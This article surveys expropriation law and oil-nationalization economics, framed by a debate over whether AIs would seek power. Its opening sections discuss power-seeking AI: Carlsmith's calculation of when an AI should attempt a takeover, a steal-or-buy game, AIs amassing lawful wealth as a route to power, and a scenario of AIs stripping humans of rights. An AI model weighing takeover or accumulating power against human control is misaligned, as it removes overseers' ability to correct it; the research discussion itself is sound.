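# Nationalization, confiscatory taxation and the insecurity of lawfully held wealth

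## The argument that states could take back an AI's lawful gains

Expropriation is the taking of private property by a state, with or without compensation. A government may nationalize a company or industry, making the state its owner. It may impose confiscatory taxation, which takes most of an asset's income or part of the asset itself. It may freeze an asset, so that the owner keeps the title but can't use or sell it. It may also win permanent forfeiture of property in court by arguing that the owner obtained it unlawfully. Oil companies, landowners, Russian magnates and foreign central banks have all lost wealth that they held lawfully at the time, or lost the use of it.

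The insecurity of lawfully held wealth has also become a premise in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some writers on AI risk expect capable AI systems to seek power over people, more or less whatever their final goals are. Sceptics reply that an AI whose goals could largely be satisfied with limited resources would expect to lose more by seeking great power than it could gain. One objection is that an AI could gain influence without seizing anything, by growing rich through work, trade and investment. The answer to this objection is that states could take the money back.

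### Why modest goals might make power a bad bargain

The expectation that AIs will seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Crawford (2023), who doubts the thesis in its extreme form, traces it to papers by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. An AI whose task is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, and it will plan better with better hardware, so it has some reason to protect itself and gather resources. The same may be true of an AI with a limited goal. Crawford quotes Bostrom's case of an AI that has only to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could spend resources on checking the count, and then on checking the check. Each check adds less than the one before, but the AI keeps checking, and keeps acquiring the means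 to do so, as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

Crawford objects that nobody would want to build such a machine. Crawford says that a plan that uses up another star to raise the odds of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 has "spectacularly bad ROI", and that useful AI systems will have to understand return on investment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that showing that power would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue power, still less that it will do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of capture, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

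That is an argument from competing values. The cost argument can do without them: it is meant to hold even for an agent with no scruples, so long as the agent can count. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what such an agent would have to count. It compares its favourite plan for taking over the world with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without a takeover. Five factors decide the comparison:

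- how good the benign alternative is by the AI's lights;
- how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing;
- how likely it thinks success is;
- how much it dislikes the worlds in which it tries and fails.

Carlsmith treats the choice as roughly one of expected value, so the factors fit into a single inequality. Let B be the value of the benign alternative, S the value of a successful takeover once the AI has subtracted whatever it dislikes about the path, F the value of a failed attempt, and p the chance of success. If success is better than failure, an attempt is rational only when

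p × S + (1 − p) × F > B, which is the same as p > (B − F) / (S − F).

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values a failed bid for power at 0 and a successful one at 100. If it can get only 10 by behaving peacefully, it should make the bid once its chance of success passes 10 per cent. An AI with modest goals might already be able to get 98 peacefully, and should then hold back unless it is more than 98 per cent sure of success. Carlsmith makes the same point about an AI that wants a single paperclip. If a bid for world power carried even a 1 per cent chance of shutdown and the loss of the paperclip, taking over the world to double-check the paperclip would look much less attractive.

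In a 2025 restatement, Carlsmith also applies the framework to a smaller crime than world conquest, that of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She gives herself an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but success would mean life on the run under another name, and failure might mean arrest. Whether she tries depends a good deal on how much she likes her job and salary.

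*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) models the threat of punishment as a short game. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare needs zinc for paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The AI moves first and either buys or steals it. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, second best if it trades honestly, and worst if it steals and is punished. Humans will punish a theft if doing so leaves them better off than letting it pass. The AI foresees their response, so it buys the zinc when the threat of punishment is credible and steals it when it isn't.

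The cost argument applies only to an AI that might fail to take over. If an AI could take over very easily and by many different routes, its chance of success, p, is close to 1, so it has little reason to fear failure, and it can probably find a route that its inhibitions don't rule out. Almost any advantage of success over the benign alternative is then enough to motivate an attempt. Carlsmith thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would be in that position if AI capabilities rose extremely fast, though he thinks this is avoidable.

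The other limit is that someone has to give AIs the modest goals the argument relies on. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to treat resources as having diminishing marginal value, so that they would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. A misaligned AI of this kind, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would often choose a likely, modest payment over a rebellion that would probably fail. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources. Both proposals aim to create the conditions in which the cost argument works, but neither gives a reason to assume that those conditions will arise on their own.

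### Growing rich within the law

Punishing theft steers an AI into the market. It sets no limit on how much the AI may come to own there.

In a July 2024 comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett centred a case for optimism on AIs gaining wealth lawfully. An AI could press for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and use the income to buy "a gargantuan number of paperclips". He argued that war would be wasteful by comparison. Anyone whose plans a conquest would upset, including other AIs, would have a motive to resist it, and the plot might leak, or fail and end in shutdown. Barnett also doubts that AIs would unite against humans, and expects any future war of conquest to be fought between mixed coalitions. His argument doesn't require AIs to be weak or to share human values. In the inequality above, the chance to get rich lawfully raises B. Barnett has also argued that an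 easy takeover need not be rational, since the advantage of conquest over compromise may shrink as conquest gets easier.

Barnett cites ordinary life as evidence, arguing that if powerful agents with different values always had reason to attack, there would have been far more attempts at conquest than history records. Erich Grunewald replied that the Neanderthals died out largely because of human activity, even though violence against them was also costly, they had every motive to fight back, and no single human was in charge. AIs might likewise outnumber humans and compete with them for land and energy. Barnett granted that a less capable population sometimes dies out beside a more capable one, and denied only that this happens by default. The distinction is fair, but Barnett still concedes a good deal, because in Grunewald's example a population can die out by losing a long competition,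 without any single violent event.

Several writers expect a long competition. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that even a paperclip maximizer, which would prefer to own everything, would compare the risk-adjusted yield of revolution with that of working, investing and buying paperclips. Assadi told Filan (2026), in *48*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that AIs will probably come to control most property whatever people do, because they will earn higher wages than humans and invest the money. *Dos Capital* is gloomier about the same outcome, arguing that if AIs get property rights, they "end up with all the capital", even if everyone respects what humans own.

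Lawful accumulation counts against the cost argument that it seemed to support, because the costs in that argument come from violence, detection and punishment, and honest work incurs hardly any of them. Thorstad, for example, would not rob the bank but still hopes to be paid every month. An AI that is content with 98 out of 100 has little reason to fight for the last 2, but it may well take them if doing so requires little effort or risk, and savings would help protect it against shutdown or interference. Carlsmith observes that Bostrom's story of an AI taking over the world to recheck one paperclip makes sense only if takeover is close to "free". Lawful wealth may come closer to that than any other source of power.

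Owen Cotton-Barratt told Barnett that whether this is alarming depends on what one fears. The lawful route is good news for someone who fears violence, because it makes the benign alternative better, but it is "of scant comfort" to someone who fears any loss of human control, because it describes how that loss could happen. Barnett called this reasonable, and elsewhere in the discussion conceded that the argument does not address a peaceful, lawful shift of control to AIs.

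Barnett does not find such a shift very bad in itself. Later in the thread under Carlsmith's essay, Barnett imagines engineers building silicon robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do. Barnett would see nothing to object to if these robots lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, and asks anyone who worries about AIs in general doing the same to explain the moral difference. Barnett does accept that some lawful futures would be worthless, such as one where AIs spread across the galaxies but none of them is sentient. Cotton-Barratt agrees that the robots should be free to grow rich, but sees the issue as one of their makers' responsibility. If an oracle said that a crèche of babies would one day be extremely influential, Cotton-Barratt argues, their carers should take more trouble than usual in raising them. Cotton-Barratt also fears that after a peaceful takeover, AIs might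 decide that humans use too many resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means, and then cull them to a small population in "something resembling a nature reserve".

This last fear is that the party that has gained the wealth will also come to make the law, and that nobody will be able to reverse the change. It does not depend on any view about the moral worth of robots. There would be much less reason for it if humans could undo the gains while they still made the law.

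### The reversibility reply

The idea that states could take back an AI's lawful gains appears in a reader's comment on *Beyond control the strategic case for AI rights*, an essay in favour of granting AIs legal rights. If AIs had amassed great wealth and humans still wrote the laws, the reader asked, would there not be "a huge incentive to simply pass a law to confiscate it?" The reader meant this as a problem for the essay, since an AI would have little reason to trust rights that a legislature could revoke. But the same idea is reassuring to anyone who fears AI wealth.

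1. States can take any wealth that its owner holds lawfully.
2. They would take it from an AI whose wealth had become threatening.
3. They would act before the wealth could protect itself, for example by buying political influence or moving out of reach.
4. The AI would foresee this.
5. So lawful accumulation is not worth the AI's while, and the cost argument stands.

AI systems cannot currently own property in their own names. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting them own property, make contracts and bring tort claims, as corporations already can. Until a legislature grants AI systems the right to own property, "AI-held" wealth means wealth held through people or companies.

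Premise 1 is about whether states can take an AI's lawful gains. The sections on the ways of taking wealth, the oil nationalizations, taxation and the two sets of Russian cases compare it with the historical record, and the section on forms of AI-held wealth applies the results. Someone who replied to the reader's comment suspected an exception, noting that blockchain technology can make property hard to confiscate.

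Premise 2 concerns whether states would be willing to confiscate the gains, and the objections to it are stronger. The same answer drew on a game that Salib and Goldstein use to model repeated trade between humans and AIs. As the commenter remembered it, after about 1,661 rounds trade has made humans so much richer that confiscation would defeat its own purpose. Assadi gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could win a war if it came to one. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

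Assadi uses Alaska to argue that AIs would leave human property alone. Filan objects that Alaskans are protected partly because other Americans can imagine being in their place, whereas highly capable AIs may not see themselves as similar to humans who produce nothing. Applied in reverse to premise 2, the objection suggests that a seizure aimed only at AIs might be easier to carry out, because human investors might not feel threatened by it. But if AIs were doing most of the useful work by then, the loss of output could be far worse than anything the other states would suffer from expropriating Alaska. The section on when governments gain from taking wealth covers these incentives in general, and the section on whether governments would take wealth from AI holders, and do so in time, tests premises 2 and 3 together.

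The section on whether the risk of seizure rescues the cost argument examines premises 4 and 5, including the difficulty that an AI that expects confiscation has less to gain from acting lawfully, and so more reason to rebel.

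## The ways a state can take private wealth

The reversibility reply begins from the premise that states can take any lawfully held wealth. "Take" covers several quite different acts. A government may buy a farmer's field for a motorway, leaving the farmer with money instead of land, or it may freeze a bank account, so that the owner still has the balance but cannot spend it.

The main legal distinction is between direct and indirect expropriation. According to *Expropriation*, a guide to investment treaties from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, a state expropriates property directly when it transfers the title or physically seizes the property. In an indirect expropriation, the owner keeps the title, but the state destroys all or nearly all of the investment's value or deprives the owner of control.

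### Eight instruments

In a compulsory purchase, which Americans call eminent domain, the state takes a particular asset, usually land, and must pay for it. Nationalization transfers a company or a whole industry to state ownership, and the state may pay in full, in part or not at all. In forfeiture, the state permanently takes property without payment, usually because a court links the property to a crime or an unlawful acquisition. In a forced sale, the state orders the owner to sell, normally to a buyer other than the state, and the owner keeps the proceeds. For example, in April 2024 the US Congress gave the Chinese company ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business or see US app stores drop the app.

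Four other instruments leave legal title with the owner, at least at first. Creeping expropriation is a series of taxes, rules or licence changes that together remove an asset's value. In *Biloune v. Ghana*, the arbitrators saw the expulsion of the man behind a resort project as the last step in such a series. Confiscatory taxation can have the same effect through a single law. An order to freeze, or immobilize, an asset usually goes to the bank, depository or other custodian that holds it for the owner. The loss of a licence ends the permission to operate, which may account for most of the value of a bank, a mine or a broadcaster.

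| Instrument | What the owner loses | Who must act | Usual speed | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory purchase | Title to one asset, in return for its price | A ministry or city with statutory powers; courts settle disputes over price | Months to years | Resale to the old owner, which is rare |
| Nationalization | Title to a company or industry | The legislature, or a president by decree | As little as a day; disputes over payment last years | Privatization or restitution |
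| Creeping expropriation | Value or control, in stages | Ministries, regulators and tax offices | Months to years | Repeal, though past losses remain |
| Confiscatory taxation | Income, or part of the asset | The legislature; the tax office collects | Usually the next tax year | Repeal for the future; refunds after a court ruling |
| Freezing | Use and sale | A ministry or court; the custodian carries out the order | Hours to days | A single order |
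| Forfeiture | Title, without payment | Usually a court, at a prosecutor's request | Months to years | Appeal |
| Forced sale | Title and control, but not the proceeds | The legislature, a regulator or a court | Months | Withdrawal of the order before the sale |
| Loss of a licence | The right to operate, and the value that depends on it | A regulator or ministry | Days to months | Reinstatement |

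A government can freeze assets quickly because one order to one custodian can be enough, wherever the owner is. Governments therefore often freeze assets first and ask a court for forfeiture later. Compulsory purchase is slower. At full market price it leaves the owner as rich as before, so it suits a government that objects to who controls a port or a power station, but not one that objects to the size of a fortune.

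### What makes a taking lawful

International law allows a state to take property if it acts for a public purpose, without discrimination and with due process of law, and pays compensation. UNCTAD finds these conditions in nearly all investment treaties and in customary international law, the rules that states follow as binding without having signed them. Investment treaties commonly let a foreign investor take the host state to arbitration. The state's own citizens generally can't do this, and rely on domestic law or a human rights treaty.

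Few takings fail the public purpose requirement, because tribunals mostly accept a government's own view of what the public needs. But when Libya took over BP's oil interests because its government believed that Britain had encouraged Iran to occupy islands in the Persian Gulf, the arbitrator refused to count political retaliation as a public purpose. In *ADC v. Hungary*, a dispute over the running of an airport, the tribunal held that a government can't meet the requirement merely by mentioning the public interest.

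The ban on discrimination allows a state to single out one foreign owner so long as the owner's nationality isn't the reason. Mexico expropriated five sugar mills from GAM, a company in which the American investor GAMI held 14.18 per cent. The tribunal that heard GAMI's claim accepted that Mexico was dealing with mills in financial trouble and had not acted because of GAMI's stake. It also treated GAMI's shares, not the mills, as GAMI's property, so GAMI had to show that the shares had lost almost all their value, and it failed to do so. Poland broke the rule when its ministers openly refused to let the Dutch firm Eureko buy a majority of an insurance company because they wanted to keep it in Polish hands.

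Due process means that the owner can challenge the taking before an independent body. The tribunal in the Hungarian airport case also expected reasonable advance notice. UNCTAD doubts that states have a general duty to give notice, especially in an emergency. Notice matters in practice because an owner who gets a warning can move assets abroad.

Countries have argued longest about compensation. In 1938 the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, told Mexico that it owed "prompt, adequate and effective" payment for land it had taken from Americans. UNCTAD explains that payment is prompt if it comes without delay, adequate if it bears a reasonable relation to market value, and effective if the currency is convertible or freely usable. Many developing countries wanted more discretion. In December 1962 the UN General Assembly passed *Resolution 1803 (XVII)*, which entitles the owner to "appropriate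 compensation" under both the taking state's own rules and international law. The vote was 87 to 2 with 12 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. The word "appropriate" made agreement easier because the United States could read it as Hull's formula, while other governments could read it as permission to pay less than full value where that was fair.

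Most recent treaties use Hull's formula. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, concluded that such treaties had "largely deprived that debate of practical significance" for foreign investors. Where no treaty applies, the debate is still open, and UNCTAD thinks "appropriate" may remain the customary standard.

A state that breaks the conditions for a lawful expropriation usually ends up owing money rather than returning the asset. Tribunals often base the damages on the same market value they would use for a lawful taking. A government that can afford the damages can therefore usually keep the asset by paying for it, even when the taking was unlawful.

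A state owes no compensation for ordinary regulation. In *Methanex v. United States*, which concerned California's restrictions on a petrol additive, the tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule, made for a public purpose and with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to make it. UNCTAD accepts that such measures may go uncompensated even when they wipe out an investment. This probably weakens owners' protection more than the old dispute over compensation does, because the government chooses which kind of measure to use.

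### Constitutional and human rights protection

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Just compensation normally means market value. The Supreme Court interprets "public use" broadly, and in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) it let a Connecticut city condemn private homes for a commercial redevelopment.

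When a rule reduces a property's value but leaves the owner's title intact, American courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central* (1978). They weigh the economic impact on the owner, the interference with investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Many investment treaties now list much the same factors. The Takings Clause does not always require compensation for forfeited property. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed Michigan to keep a car without compensating its innocent co-owner, Tina Bennis, whose husband had committed a sexual offence in it.

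In Europe the main text is Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights. It begins: "Every natural or legal person is entitled to the peaceful enjoyment of his possessions." A "legal person" includes a company. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of N.K.M. v. Hungary* (2013), the article contains three rules. The first is this right to peaceful enjoyment. The second allows a state to deprive people of possessions only in the public interest and under conditions laid down by law. The third allows states to control the use of property and to secure the payment of taxes and penalties.

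Whichever rule applies, the state must strike a "fair balance" between the general interest and the owner's rights. The article doesn't mention compensation, but the Court expects a state that expropriates to pay a sum reasonably related to the property's value. It accepts less than full market value for some public aims. Forfeiture again gets lighter treatment. In *AGOSI v. the United Kingdom* the Court classed it as a control on use, although the owner had lost the property for good.

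### Where a tax becomes a taking

Every tax takes property, so the legal question is which taxes do so impermissibly. The arbitrators in *Occidental v. Ecuador* accepted that a tax can amount to expropriation, but didn't find that the tax in that case did. Some governments have also kept some control over the decision. Under the United States' 2004 model treaty, an investor who claims that a tax is an expropriation must first refer the question to the tax authorities of both countries. If the authorities agree within 180 days that it is not, the claim cannot proceed.

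N.K.M., the applicant in the Strasbourg case, had been a Hungarian civil servant for 30 years when the government dismissed her in 2011. The law entitled her to eight months' severance pay. A new tax took 98 per cent of the part above 3.5 million forints (about €12,000). This came to roughly 52 per cent of the whole payment, compared with a general income tax rate of 16 per cent.

The judges unanimously found a violation, yet they wrote that the rate "cannot be decisive in itself". They relied on her circumstances. The tax fell on a small group of dismissed public employees and came into force about ten weeks before her job ended, with no transition. She was out of work, she had acted in good faith, and nobody had assessed her individual case. Three of the seven judges added that they read the judgment as leaving intact the old principle that states decide on taxes and the Court steps in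 only when a tax is arbitrary or has no reasonable foundation.

Leijten (2013) worried that the Court's reasoning would invite misuse by later applicants. *Strasbourg rules that excessive tax rates offend A1P1* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) argues instead that the very wealthy should take little comfort from a case with such unusual facts, and notes that British top rates had once reached 98 per cent too. The second reading seems better, because a rich owner who faces a general tax and has time to prepare could use hardly any of N.K.M.'s arguments.

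French law has no fixed limit either, though it looks stricter. As a presidential candidate in February 2012, François Hollande promised a 75 per cent rate on income above €1 million. The Constitutional Council struck the measure down that December. Dyevre explains in *75% Millionaire Tax Rate Ruled Unconstitutional* that the Council objected because the tax applied to individuals and not to households. A couple earning €999,000 each would have paid nothing extra, while a household with a single earner just above €1 million would have paid. The Council expressly left open whether 75 per cent was "confiscatory".

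The Constitutional Council did apply that test to other taxes in the same ruling. The test comes from Article 13 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which requires citizens to share taxes according to their means. The tax lawyer Daniel Gutmann compares the results in CMS's *L'impôt confiscatoire au sens de la décision du Conseil constitutionnel*. The Council rejected rates of 68.2 per cent on gains from stock options, about 75 per cent on the top slice of very large company pensions, and 90.5 per cent on anonymous bonds, but left in place an existing charge of 75.5 per cent on the same bonds. Gutmann suggests that a rate may be higher if it applies only above a threshold, as with the pensions, or if it is meant to fight tax evasion, as with the bonds.

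In 2013 France's Constitutional Council approved a levy of up to 75 per cent after the government moved it from high earners to the companies that paid them, according to JURIST's *French Constitutional Council approves income tax on wealthy* (2013).

For taxes on wealth itself, France's Conseil constitutionnel compares the total burden with the owner's income. The case file for its *Décision n° 2018-755 QPC* (2019) collects the rulings. In August 2012 the Council ruled that Parliament couldn't bring back an older, heavier wealth-tax scale without a cap or something equivalent. In December it accepted a top rate of 1.5 per cent, together with a cap that held wealth and income taxes to 75 per cent of the year's income. The August ruling also allowed an extra wealth levy with no cap, partly because Parliament had imposed it for 2012 alone. A one-off levy may therefore be constitutional even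 if the same burden every year would not be.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a government taxes all income above €1 million a year at 100 per cent. Someone who earns €1.1 million loses about 9 per cent of it, while someone whose €10 billion fortune yields €500 million keeps only 0.2 per cent of the yield. For the owner of that fortune, the tax is confiscatory by any definition. French courts would almost certainly strike it down. A general tax announced well in advance would stand a better chance at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg than the Hungarian tax did.

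An investment tribunal would ask whether the investment as a whole had lost nearly all its value. An asset that the owner can still sell to people below the ceiling does not meet that test. In *Glamis Gold v. United States*, the claim failed because a mining project that the investor had valued at $49.1 million was still worth more than $20 million after the government's measures.

Such a tax also takes none of the €10 billion the owner already has, though it stops the owner from adding to it out of income. It doesn't reach a rise in the value of unsold shares unless the law counts that rise as income. The French Council resisted a similar step in 2012, when it refused to let Parliament count unrealized gains in calculating the wealth-tax cap.

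A freeze with no end date, such as the European Union's freeze on Russian central bank reserves, is harder to classify. The owner loses control immediately, and loss of control can be enough for an indirect expropriation, but tribunals normally also require the loss to be permanent. In *SD Myers v. Canada*, a temporary export ban didn't qualify because it had only delayed the investor's opportunity. But the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal found takings in several cases where Iran had appointed "temporary" managers to American-owned companies, because after the revolution the owners had no realistic prospect of regaining the companies. By that reasoning, a freeze becomes a taking once the owner can no longer reasonably expect release, regardless of its official label.

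A small calculation shows how gradual the change is. Let q be the chance each year that the government lifts the freeze, and r the yearly return available elsewhere, and suppose that the frozen asset earns its owner nothing. As a share of its normal value, the asset is then worth

q / (q + r).

If r is 5 per cent, the asset keeps half its value when q is also 5 per cent, and a sixth when q is 1 per cent. A loss of five-sixths comes close to the near-total deprivation that tribunals look for, but a loss of half does not, even though the two orders might have identical wording. In both cases the money still exists and a later government can release it, whereas it can't release tax revenue that an earlier government has spent.

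### Who binds the lawmaker

The law protects an owner only as far as the state that makes it is itself bound. The French government gave way in 2012 and redrafted its tax, but the Hungarian government did not. Dyevre reports a suspicion that Hollande had promised the French tax because he could trust the Constitutional Council to block it.

Hungary's Parliament passed the 98 per cent tax in July 2010 and amended the constitution so that the tax could apply from the start of that year. On 26 October the Constitutional Court annulled it as excessive and punitive. A new bill appeared the same day. By 16 November Parliament had passed the tax again, this time backdated to 2005. It had also amended the constitution a second time, so that the court could review tax and budget laws only on a few grounds, such as human dignity. In May 2011 the court struck out the extension back to 2005 on the ground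 of human dignity. Three days later Parliament re-enacted the tax for income since January 2010.

N.K.M. received her notice that same month. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights awarded her €11,000 in damages, slightly more than she had lost to the tax, and €6,000 in costs. By then Hungary's Constitutional Court could no longer decide whether the tax was confiscatory, but the European Court could still hear her complaint because Hungary's Parliament could not amend the European Convention on Human Rights.

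## When taking pays for a government, and what holds it back

Governments take much less property than they could. Even from 1960 to 1976, when expropriation was at its peak, developing countries took fewer than 5 per cent of the foreign-owned firms on their territory. *I'll pay you later*, a study of oil contracts by Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), cites this count by the political scientist Stephen Kobrin. One reason is that investors don't build factories where they expect the government to take them. The other is that a government often loses more by taking property than it gains.

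### The commitment problem

Suppose a foreign company can spend 100 on a year's production and sell the output for 150. The government promises to tax only 20, which leaves the company a profit of 30. The government gains if the company believes this promise and invests, but once the company has spent the money, the government could take all 150. A company that foresees this stays away, and neither side gains anything. This is the commitment problem, in which a government can't bind itself or its successors to a promise not to take wealth later.

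Two private firms that sign a contract can rely on a court to enforce it. The economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin point out on VoxEU, an economics website, that a government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. The government therefore has to find its promise worth keeping even without outside enforcement.

Repeat business can make honesty more profitable for a government than seizure. Suppose a company would return every year unless the government seized its assets, after which it would never come back. An honest government collects 20 now and 20 in every later year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that income is worth 220 today, more than the 150 the government could seize. At 20 per cent it is worth only 120, and the government does better by taking. A government that expects to lose office soon is in much the same position as one facing a high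 interest rate.

The temptation also changes over the life of an investment. Raymond Vernon described this change as the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarizes his theory. At the start the company has the stronger position, because it has the money and the skills and can still go elsewhere. Once it has built the mine or the pipeline, it can't move it, and local engineers gradually learn to run it. The government can then demand higher taxes, more local hiring and eventually ownership.

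The idea that bargaining power shifts towards the host government over time fits some industries much better than others. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Relative bargaining power explained how host governments treated them, but it did not shift towards the host as it does in mining and oil. A likely reason is that manufacturers keep bringing in new products and technology, so they always have something left to withhold.

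Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Weakening the state would leave owners unprotected against everyone else. His solution is political institutions that make the state's promises credible, and he gives federalism much of the credit for the security of property in England and the United States. In a federation, a region that taxes too heavily may lose people and capital to its neighbours.

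### Why nationalize what you could tax

Nationalization is puzzling if private companies produce oil more cheaply than the state, because the government could leave them in charge and collect a tax that rises with the oil price. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) presents a model of why governments sometimes nationalize anyway.

The players are a government and a foreign oil company, and both care only about their expected income, now and later. Neither can make a binding promise. As a 2007 version of the work, *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, has it, the government cannot commit itself to leave the company alone, and the company cannot commit itself to pay high taxes. A Russian version, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin's *Цены на нефть и риск национализации* (2008), sets out what happens in each period:

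1. The world oil price becomes known.
2. The government decides whether to nationalize. If it does, it gets that period's oil revenue, pays a one-off cost, C, and runs the industry from then on.
3. If it doesn't, the company sells the oil and either pays its taxes or evades them.
4. The company chooses how much to invest for the next period. If it has evaded its taxes, the state takes over.

C stands for the legal and political trouble a seizure causes the government, such as a fight with the courts, a broken treaty or foreign sanctions. The state is also a less efficient producer than the company, and must spend γ, a number greater than 1, to achieve what the company achieves by spending 1. After a nationalization, no private company will come back.

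The company's option to evade limits how much the government can tax it. If it evades, it keeps all of this period's revenue but loses the business, so it will pay only if the tax and the new investment together cost no more than the business's future value to it. A higher oil price today doesn't raise that limit, because in the model each period's price is drawn independently from the same distribution. When the price jumps, the company gets a windfall that the government can't tax and can capture only by nationalizing.

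The government never does so if even the highest possible price is too low to tempt it. With the company investing the efficient amount, this requires

p_max / P ≤ C / R + [δ(1 − α) / (1 − δ)] × [1 − γ^(−α/(1 − α))].

Here p_max is the highest possible price, P is the average price, and R is one period's revenue at the average price. δ is today's value of one dollar of income next period. α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to investment. C / R is the cost of a seizure, measured in periods of normal revenue. The rest of the right-hand side is what the government would lose by running the industry less efficiently forever.

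As an invented example, if α is 0.5, δ is 0.9, γ is 1.25 and a seizure costs one year's normal revenue, the right-hand side is 1.9, so the company is safe only if the oil price can never exceed 1.9 times its average. If the state were a worse producer, with γ at 1.5, the limit would rise to 2.5. If the government were less patient, with δ at 0.8 and γ back at 1.25, the limit would fall to 1.4. Between 1972 and 1974 the actual price roughly quadrupled, from under $12 to $46 a barrel in 2005 dollars.

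When the condition fails, the government nationalizes once the price rises above a certain threshold, because the windfall is then worth more to it than the future taxes, even though it will run the industry worse than the company did. The company knows this and invests less, so the government collects less tax even in the years when it keeps its word. The government would have been better off if it could have committed at the start not to nationalize.

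This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the company can evade tax. A government that could collect its tax at the export terminal would have less reason to nationalize. There is some evidence that owners hide profits. In *The Resource Curse*, Durnev and Guriev studied 72 industries in 51 countries over 16 years. They argue that companies whose profits depend on resource prices disclose less to reduce the risk of expropriation.

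Stroebel and van Benthem, in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, reach a similar result with a model that has no tax evasion, in which the company doesn't know how much a seizure would cost the government. Even the best contract leaves some chance of expropriation, presumably because terms generous enough to deter every possible government would cost the company too much. They tested the theory on 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries.

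Another explanation is that high prices make private owners richer and therefore more politically influential, and a government may expropriate them to curb that influence. Guriev and colleagues, who trace the idea to Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, find it unconvincing because a government strong enough to expropriate a company should also be strong enough to make it pay taxes. But their own model assumes a government that can expropriate a company and can't make it pay taxes. A tax also leaves the owner in control of the company, so it wouldn't satisfy a government that objects to that control.

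### What the oil record shows

The published article covers 1960 to 2006. The Russian version covers 1955 to 2003 and counts 98 expropriations in 40 countries, most of them in the 1970s. It includes only foreign-owned oil producers, and it counts formal expropriations, seizures outside the law, forced sales, and any forced change of contract that transferred ownership. The VoxEU summary gives 73 nationalizations for 1960 to 2002, so the total evidently depends a good deal on the counting method.

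Takings were rare, occurring in 91 of 5,064 country-years (one country in one year), or 1.8 per cent. Among countries that ever took an oil company, the figure was 6.1 per cent. Where several companies operated, the seizure hazard for a single company (the chance per year that a government will take an asset its owner still holds) was presumably lower than the country-level rate.

To test the model, Guriev and colleagues estimated how the odds of a taking changed with the oil price and with political institutions. For the price, they used only the part that the previous year's price and the long-run trend could not predict. The estimates below compare each country only with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between countries, such as religion or colonial history. They cover 38 countries and 1,481 country-years.

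| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | What it implies for the odds of a taking |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected rise in the oil price | 1.92 (0.29) | A price twice as high as expected multiplies them by about 3.8 |
| Constraints on the executive, scale of 1 to 7 | −0.25 (0.09) | Each step up cuts them by about 22 per cent |
| Democracy, scale of 0 to 10 (separate regression) | −0.23 (0.08) | Each step up cuts them by about 21 per cent |
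| Change of leader that year | 0.66 (0.31) | They nearly double |

The price effect is large and barely changes across versions of the regression, but it is less certain than its small standard error suggests. Every country faces the same world price, so the 1,481 country-years contain fewer than 50 separate price observations, and the 1970s dominate them. Guriev and colleagues also acknowledge that nationalizations could have pushed up the price, or that the 1973 Arab–Israeli war could have caused both the price rise and some of the takings. They doubt the war explanation because exporters that wanted a higher price could have raised taxes instead.

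The result for institutions is weaker. It disappears in simple comparisons between countries once the regression controls for literacy, income, population and oil output. It remains in comparisons over time, but adding national income shrinks the coefficient on executive constraints to −0.17, with a standard error of 0.10. The comparisons over time also leave out every country that never nationalized an oil company, because the outcome never varies in those countries.

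*Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry* (Mahdavi 2014) studies 62 oil producers between 1945 and 2005. In Mahdavi's account, a leader weighs extra revenue, jobs for supporters and public anger at foreign profits against lower efficiency, foreign retaliation and opposition at home. The study counts a nationalization when a state sets up an oil company in which it holds a majority stake. By this measure, there have been only 45 since the 1930s.

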